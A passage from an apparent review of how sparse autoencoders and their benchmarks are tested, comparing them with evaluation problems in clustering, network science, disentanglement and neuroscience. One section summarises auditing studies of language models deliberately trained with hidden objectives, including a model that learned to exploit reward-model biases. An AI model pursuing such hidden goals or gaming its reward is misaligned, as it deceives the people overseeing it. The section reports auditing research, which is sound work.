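These directions form a supervised dictionary, meaning one built with labels. To change the answer from Ana to Eva, the experimenter subtracts Ana's direction and adds Eva's. Makelov and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the desired attribute. The two methods gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time.

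The prompt's attributes are certain, and the edits show that the three directions carry much of the relevant information, but other sets of attributes might work too. An edit can also succeed by changing the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as in a case that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe.

To test SAEs, Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm choose a few latents to add or remove for each prompt, regardless of what the latents meant. An SAE could therefore do well even if it divided up the information differently. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change which name came first but had little success changing the answer. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. They did about as well as a baseline of SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at their random initial values.

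In the final version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires) were competitive with the supervised dictionary. The earlier, less favourable result was therefore at least partly due to the SAE design.

The 2024 version also describes a problem the team called feature occlusion. At one point in the network, the answer and the repeated name affected the output about equally. The SAEs found latents for many of the answers but few of the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the team shrank the directions for the answers, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A simulated benchmark could test for this by planting two equally common groups of features with slightly different strengths.

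*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. In its causal-variable track, a method has to find the features that carry a known variable of the task. The score depends on whether changing those features alters the model's behaviour as expected (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the relevant directions. SAE features did no better than individual neurons, which get no such training. That is a worse result for SAEs than their unsurprising loss to a method trained for the task.

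The results for SAEs differ partly because the tests differ. Makelov and colleagues got their best results with SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, and their algorithm could choose different latents for each prompt, both of which should make editing easier. In the later shared task on the benchmark, non-linear methods substantially improved results. But a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the network doesn't use, so a higher score is not always better evidence about the network.

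### Language models with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models favour. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The training documents described invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that its training had not rewarded.

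Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model. SAEs helped, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how well SAEs would have worked alone.

A later collection, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples.

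Planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a single subject, can make it unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models' activations on the first few words of unrelated text before and after such training. Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only prompt the model. The team suspects that overfitting causes the traces, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them.

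In all these models, we know the training data and can check that the behaviour occurs, but we don't know what form it takes inside the network. A planted objective, for example, might be a single feature or many habits. An SAE might also detect traces of fine-tuning rather than the objective. Anyone testing SAEs on such a model should also try the simple before-and-after comparison, and repeat the test on a model whose fine-tuning data included ordinary text. If the SAE succeeds only on the narrowly trained model, it may not find behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

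## Checking the measures used on real language models

MCC and the recovered share both require a list of the true features, so nobody can compute them for an ordinary language model. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which measure something that a good set of features should make possible, such as predicting a label from a single latent. An experimenter can check a proxy metric by testing whether it rises and falls with recovery on planted data, or by applying it to SAEs that can't have learned much and seeing whether the score drops.

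### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight metrics into what has become the standard test suite for SAEs. They argue that good reconstruction at a low L0 is not enough, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. It could simply give each activation its own latent, which would explain nothing. Five of the eight metrics matter for the tests that follow:

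- Sparse probing selects the latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with one latent suggests that the latent tracks the concept.
- Automated interpretation has a language model describe a latent after reading texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.
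- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then predicts profession on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and sets to zero the latents that matter most for one class. The score is high if this harms that class's classifier much more than the others.
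- RAVEL transfers latent values from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, so that the language model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone.

The remaining metrics measure absorption, the removal of unwanted knowledge, and how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

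Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at L0 values of about 40 to 200, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later got a similar result on planted features. But the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the labelled concepts only weakly. How strongly the five results favour Matryoshka SAEs also depends on whether the metrics are sound.

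### Testing the metrics on planted features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin, May 2026) examined six of the SAEBench metrics. The main test used the 35 SAEs that Chanin had trained on the planted features of SynthSAEBench, three damaged SAEs as controls, and one perfect SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common planted features.

Chanin then rebuilt three kinds of proxy metric with planted features in place of human concepts. For sparse probing, the task was to predict whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active. TPP used groups of four sibling features, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees. Automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so planted activations can't test either.

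The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the recovery scores across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the metric and the recovery score rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
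| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 (usual setting) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (usual setting) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well. It also passed a negative control, since its correlation with MCC was weak or negative when the features were too rare to expect SAEs of this size to learn them. But it barely distinguished good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE predicted single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Some of the correlation may also come from L0, because MCC tended to rise slightly or level off as L0 increased, and sparse probing doesn't penalise latents for firing too often.

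TPP was unrelated to MCC at its usual setting, and SAEs with a higher F1 tended to get lower TPP scores. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, despite its better result in the table. Its correlation with MCC also turned negative when it removed 50 or more latents, possibly because a good SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so removing hundreds also destroys information the classifier needs. A poor SAE spreads the feature over many latents, so its score may improve as more of them are removed.

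Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the simulated model, and emphasises that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10:

| Simulated model | Trained SAEs | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| More variable strengths | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Firing rates halved | 5 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times higher | 5 | +1.00 | −0.10 |

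This range is weaker evidence against SCR than it seems, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation for five items in random order has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing's correlation varied just as widely. Chanin attributes sparse probing's correlation of zero in one variant to an unusual relationship between MCC and L0, but a similar anomaly could explain SCR's −0.10. The low ranking of the perfect SAE and the negative correlations across 35 SAEs are better reasons to distrust SCR.

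### What a damaged SAE scores

Chanin also ran the metrics on damaged copies of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. One copy kept its encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Another had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretation | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
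| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had almost no effect on sparse probing or automated interpretation because both use only the encoder. They depend on when latents fire, not on the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. Sparse probing could still correlate with MCC, which scores directions, because an ordinary SAE learns its encoder and decoder together.

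The scores that use the planted features also fail to detect the shuffling. MCC can match directions to features in any order, so shuffling the directions leaves it unchanged, and the version of F1 that Chanin used doesn't involve the decoder. Explained variance would reveal the damage.

SCR and TPP fell to about zero for both damaged SAEs, so they can detect a broken decoder even though they rank working SAEs badly. On sparse probing, however, the random SAE scored 0.744, which would look like a respectable result without a control.

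### Noise and training curves

To measure noise, Chanin ran each metric five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The figure is √2, because both scores are noisy, times 2.78, which allows for having only five runs.)

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
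|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The sae-probes metric is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics tested. It comes from work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used it to show that SAEs did worse than simpler classifiers.

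Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. At the usual setting of ten, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAE with the same sparsity as one of them. Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric, since it implies that training makes an SAE worse. But training only lowers the loss, and a dictionary with absorption can have a lower loss than the correct one, so some of the decline could reflect SAEs actually getting worse. The results on planted features make a fault in the metrics more likely, but they don't rule out some real decline in the SAEs.

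Small design changes were hard to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores clearly separated the versions, and four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were two settings of sae-probes and the overall RAVEL score. The four versions may have been almost equally good, in which case there was little difference for the other 27 scores to measure.

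Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to compare SAEs. Without those two metrics, the Matryoshka design keeps three of its five SAEBench wins, on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the metrics with frozen baselines, which are SAEs that can't learn normally because some of their weights stay random. They used three kinds:

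- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds for firing and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama. They report that the baselines match ordinary SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

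These figures take the best baseline for each metric. The sparse probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL result from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma show:

| SAE (L0 of 160) | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
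| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Even the frozen decoder in the table contained some information about the language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions tended to point where the activations varied most. With directions drawn uniformly at random, explained variance was only 0.430.

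Across both models and two SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with baselines 30 times on each of three metrics, using three seeds per SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the baselines were equally good. On automated interpretation, which had only a single run, the soft-frozen SAE nearly matched the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90), but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

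An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because the score averages success at making a change and success at leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to that. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. One frozen baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only the RAVEL results on layer 12 of Gemma are therefore very informative about editing, and there the soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline that performed comparably to the trained SAEs.

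### Why a soft-frozen latent isn't random

A soft-frozen latent has much more freedom than its name suggests. Let r be its random starting direction and f a feature direction perpendicular to r, both of length 1. The latent can then learn

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity is 0.8 to r, which satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 to f. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to that feature. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore far above chance, and slightly higher than the 0.58 that a latent midway between three perpendicular features has to each of them.

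Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen latents are very unlikely to align with real features, and calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any latent. But their calculation covers only exact alignment, and every latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some feature. The encoder is unconstrained, so it can also learn when each feature is present.

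Their test of stricter limits shows that this freedom matters. The table's first column gives the lowest similarity they allowed to the starting direction, and the second gives the highest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature under that limit.

| Minimum similarity to start | Maximum similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
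| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen, uniformly random) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing a similarity of just 0.31 to a feature raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.562 to 0.681. Soft-frozen SAEs may therefore score well on RAVEL because of what they learned, in which case their scores are not evidence that random directions suffice. Sparse probing with one latent shows no such pattern, and the fully frozen decoder did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones. This fits the results for the damaged SAEs, where sparse probing also didn't depend on the decoder.

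The fully frozen baselines are better controls. They show that a sparse probing score of about 0.7 is little evidence that an SAE has learned its directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric.

### Whether TopK's advantage carries over

TopK SAEs recovered far more features than the other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' simulated data. On Gemma, however, frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data and doesn't transfer to real activations.

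This conclusion depends on metrics that, according to the same paper, cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. If a frozen SAE and a trained one can score alike, the scores don't show whether the trained one recovered more features. The results could look the same whether TopK recovered many true features on Gemma or hardly any. The experiment also compared TopK with frozen versions of itself, whereas its advantage on planted data was over other designs.

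The conclusion may still be right, since TopK's advantage didn't hold in every case even on planted data. A direct test could compare TopK with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, at the same L0 and dictionary size, on a network with known variables, such as the chess model.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also used several versions of each model that had learned little or nothing, including the model before training and a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers on the same scale. A further control kept the model's trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

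For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by automated interpretation. On the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the control with changing word vectors scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the random and trained versions. The gap between them was wider for the smallest models.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because each word always enters it as the same vector. In the untrained version of the largest model, for example, one latent fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe but reveal nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded consistently to many different words with a related meaning.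 Latents from random networks mostly remained specific to one or a few words, but the average interpretability score did not show this difference.

One objection is that a random network isn't free of structure, so the SAE may be describing it correctly. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths z. Random layers can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the language. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The evidence for Pythia models supports this modest claim well. Heap and colleagues got similar results with several dictionary sizes and, on two of the smaller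 models, with ten times more training data.

Other studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. SAEs recovered far more of the board from chess and Othello models that had learned to play than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language, because useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare. The type of score could matter just as much, since a network has to combine many moves to work out where every piece stands, whereas a latent can get a good interpretability score by detecting one word.

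Anthropic had also found that automated interpretation could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. This fits with Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap between trained and random models was wider in small models. Consistency across training runs may be a better check on larger models, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that it fell sharply on a randomised GPT-2.

### Practical tasks and simpler methods

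An SAE that outperforms simpler methods on a task is useful whether or not it has found the true features. Three studies from 2025 tested whether SAEs do this and found that they did not. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and on the original activations. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the SAE classifiers did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce or noisy and when the test data differed from the training data.

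*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. Prompting did better than SAEs, and so did a direction calculated as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety-related classification task.

The choice of baseline explains some of the more favourable results. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which SAE classifiers did better than classifiers that used only the activation at the last word of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues added baselines that used activations from the whole text, much of the apparent advantage of comparable SAE classifiers disappeared. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the baselines may not explain the whole disagreement.

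Later results are mixed. In a 2026 test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, directions found by subtracting averages scored 84.5, while SAE directions scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the SAE may not be the whole cause of the gap. In another 2026 study, edits based on SAE features improved sentiment classification by 37 points with one prompt wording but by only 3 with another. SAEs have also helped remove information about language from text embeddings, which improved searches across languages.

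An SAE's features can be correct even when a simple classifier outperforms them. Logistic regression can use all of the activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A human label may also combine several features, as "contains the letter L" combines upper and lower case. These results matter most to someone who already knows what to detect and has labelled examples. For that person, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned classifier on the original activations.

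Peng and others argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled, while a classifier needs labels for a concept someone has already thought of. Lamsiyah and colleagues think the case for SAEs is strongest when researchers can reuse one detailed set of features across many questions.

SAEs may help researchers discover concepts they didn't know to look for, which is a good reason not to judge SAEs by classification alone, but the usual metrics provide little evidence that they do. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all begin with concepts that the experimenter chose. Automated interpretation doesn't start with chosen concepts, but it gives high scores to latents that detect single words in random networks. The closest tests of discovery so far are the audits of models with hidden behaviours, but they didn't isolate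 what SAEs contributed. A more direct test would give two groups of investigators the same model and the same amount of time. One group would use an SAE, the other would use a simpler way of finding patterns, such as clustering the activations, and the test would count how many planted behaviours each group found.

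## How simulated benchmarks fared in other fields

A good score on simulated data helps people choose a method only if it predicts how well the method works on real data. SAE researchers can rarely check this, but researchers who study clusters, networks and images have been able to check more often because some of their real datasets come with labels. Neuroscientists have no complete account of the brain to check their methods against, but two researchers tried those methods on a computer chip whose workings they knew completely.

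### Clusters in real data

Hennig's neutral comparison of nine clustering methods included 30 real datasets with already assigned classes. Hennig gave each method the correct number of classes, but the average adjusted Rand index was still only 0.28 (chance level is 0). Choosing the best method for each dataset in hindsight would have raised the average to 0.46.

Recovery depended partly on the kind of clusters each method makes. Single linkage, which keeps joining the two closest groups, produced clusters with the widest gaps between them, but it was not the best method on any of the 30 datasets because the given classes tended to overlap. A simulated test with wide gaps between clusters would have made it look better than it was on these datasets. The given classes were also more bell-shaped than random clusterings of the same data, and a method that fits bell-shaped clouds did best on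 eight datasets, more than any other method. But the effect of shape was small, and the datasets differed so much that Hennig doubts anyone could predict recovery well from the properties of the clusters.

The choice of score mattered too. Single linkage was the best method on 11 datasets when measured by variation of information. One of these datasets described 440 wholesale customers, and single linkage put 439 of them in one cluster and the remaining customer in the other. This result scored about 0 on the adjusted Rand index.

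Hennig used no simulated data, so the study can't show whether simulations would have predicted these results. In *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023), Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues tested this directly on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, which biologists cluster to find cell types. They used six simulators to imitate eight real datasets with labelled cell types, then ran nine clustering methods on both the real and simulated data.

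The methods consistently scored higher on the simulated data, and their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on the real data. More realistic simulators didn't always produce more faithful rankings. The simulator muscat was among the best at reproducing the statistics of real datasets, but the rankings of clustering methods on its simulated data were among the least faithful. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the methods were hard to tell apart on the simpler datasets.

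Simulations did better when the task was to remove differences between batches of cells that laboratories had measured separately. For most simulators, the scores of six correction methods on simulated data correlated well with their scores on real data. A simulator can therefore be good enough for comparing methods on one task but not on another.

### Communities in networks

Community detection is clustering for networks. It looks for groups of nodes, such as people, with many links to one another and fewer to everyone else. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, tested 11 methods on a generated network with 40 planted communities and on real networks with labelled groups. They matched each labelled group to the detected community that overlapped with it most, and divided the number of nodes in both by the number in either. These are the average scores for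 three of the methods:

| Network | Labelled groups | Infomap | Louvain | LinkCommunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, 1,000 nodes | Planted communities | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Karate club, 34 members | Factions after a split | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Email signatures, 81,036 addresses | Email domains | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Computer science co-authors, 317,080 people | Publication venues | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
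| LiveJournal, 4.8 million users | User groups | 0.14 | 0.09 | Not reported |

Eight of the 11 methods scored above 0.9 on the generated network, but none did well on the large real ones. Scores on the generated network also didn't reliably show which method to use. Ganxis scored only 0.05 on it, but 0.97 on a network of political blogs, the highest score of any method there. LinkCommunities was among the worst methods on the generated network but among the best on several large real ones. However, it returned far more communities than the other methods, which made a close match to each labelled group more likely, and most of its communities matched no labelled group.

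The low scores came from a mismatch between the objective and the labels, not from poor optimisation. The Louvain method looks for a grouping that maximises modularity, which measures how many more links fall within groups than chance would predict. On a network of internet systems labelled by country, grouping by country gave a modularity of 0.38, while Louvain found a grouping with 0.52. Similarly, an SAE's loss can be lower for another dictionary than for the planted one.

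Hric and colleagues offered two explanations. The methods may rely on a wrong assumption about what a community looks like, or the links may not contain enough information to recover the labels. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that labels should not serve as the right answer at all. A mismatch could mean that the method failed, but also that the labels are unrelated to the links, that they describe a different aspect of the network, or that the network has no detectable communities. Peel and colleagues say most researchers assume that the method failed.

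Their main example is the karate club in the table. After a dispute, the club split into two factions, which researchers usually treat as the true communities. The network also divides well into leaders and followers. A standard statistical model of communities gives that division, while a variant that allows some members to have more links than others gives one closer to the factions. If the original study had recorded only who the club's officers were, the standard model might have looked like the better method on the same network.

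Peel and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible community detection problems, every method has the same accuracy. The theorem has limited practical relevance because it gives every problem equal weight, and most of them have no regular structure to find. In *No free lunch in community detection?*, Peixoto (2021) objects that this equal weighting is incompatible with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Peel and colleagues accept that one method may be best for a restricted class of networks.

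Their argument about labels is stronger. It led them to develop a test of whether the labels are related to the links at all. Mangold and Roth (2023, *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*) later proposed a way to measure the strength of that relationship and identify its form. Fortunato and Hric, two of the researchers behind the 2014 comparison, call community detection an ill-defined problem in their 2016 guide, *Community detection in networks*. Still, the methods would have failed someone who wanted to recover people's email domains from the email network, whatever else they found.

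### Factors behind images

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to learn disentangled representations, in which each number captures one factor behind an image, such as an object's colour or size. They mostly tested their methods on simple computer-drawn images, because the program that drew an image recorded its factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the method and the data. Suppose brightness and size vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

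u = (brightness + size)/√2

v = (brightness − size)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that takes u and v, converts them back to brightness and size, and draws the image would produce exactly the same collection of images, so no one can tell from the images alone which pair is the true one. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with continuous distributions.

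Sparsity can remove this ambiguity, just as it can make a dictionary identifiable.

The experiments were also discouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting could outscore a run with a good one. Users couldn't reliably identify the good runs from scores that don't require labels, such as reconstruction error.

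They then tested whether a setting that did well on one set of images would also do well on another. When both the images and the score changed, the chosen setting beat a randomly chosen model 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance. When only the random seed changed, it did so 80.7% of the time.

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) reported more encouraging results. The team built a platform with a robotic arm and photographed objects while varying seven factors, including the object's shape and colour and the height of the camera. They also simulated the same scenes in two versions, one almost indistinguishable from the photographs and one deliberately simple. Each of the three versions, including the photographs, contained about a million images. The team trained 270 models, using six methods, five settings and three seeds on each version.

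Models trained on simulated images did poorly when applied directly to the photographs. But using simulation results to choose a method and setting for models trained on the photographs worked fairly well. That choice beat a random one 72% of the time with the realistic simulation and 78% with the simple one. This small difference could be due to chance, since the team used only three seeds. Results probably transferred better than in the earlier study because these simulations shared all seven factors with the photographs and differed only in appearance.

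The longer version of the 2018 study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores don't always agree on which representations are disentangled. Locatello and colleagues recommended that researchers state their assumptions and consider using extra information, such as which images share a factor or the order of frames in a video. They also asked for evidence of practical benefits, since better disentanglement had not reliably reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

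### A microprocessor in place of a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Their data came from a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare each result with the truth.

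They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the remaining 385 were essential to only one game, even though they carry out basic operations, such as adding numbers, that are not specific to any game. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this test that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

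Other analyses also mixed real findings with misleading ones. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five the researchers examined controlled brightness directly. The researchers also used a method for inferring which parts of the chip influence which others. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in at least one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

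The analysis most like an SAE was non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as weighted sums of a few learned patterns. Jonas and Kording extracted six patterns and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the clock that synchronises the chip, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method recovered real variables without labels, but they explained little about how the chip fetches, interprets and carries out instructions.

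In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains behave somewhat randomly, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski argued that nobody should expect methods for understanding a brain to work on a chip that a small team of engineers designed.

Jonas and Kording accept that the chip and the brain are very different, but reply that the chip should be easier to understand because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and lets researchers run any experiment on it. This is a good reply for methods that struggle with noise or limited data, but it is less convincing for methods that rely on specialised parts, since brain areas may be more specialised than transistors. The experiment was also narrow, and Jonas and Kording say that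 disabling transistors could have given more meaningful results if the chip had repeated a single operation. The experiment is a good warning against over-interpreting such analyses, but it can't show how often they mislead neuroscientists about real brains.

### How SAEs compare

SAE researchers face the same problem with labels as network scientists. For example, a low sparse probing score may mean that the SAE missed a feature, or that the language model doesn't represent the concept as labeled. The chess model, for instance, tracked "my king" rather than "the white king".

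Random seeds seem to be less of a problem for SAEs on simulated data than they were for disentanglement methods. Seeds accounted for about 41% of the variation in disentanglement scores, but results for most SAE designs on SynthSAEBench barely changed between seeds. SAE researchers can also collect as many activations as they need, change one feature and see how the network's output responds, which is impossible with a fixed collection of flowers or a karate club's records. But researchers could do all of this with the microprocessor too, so unlimited access doesn't guarantee understanding.

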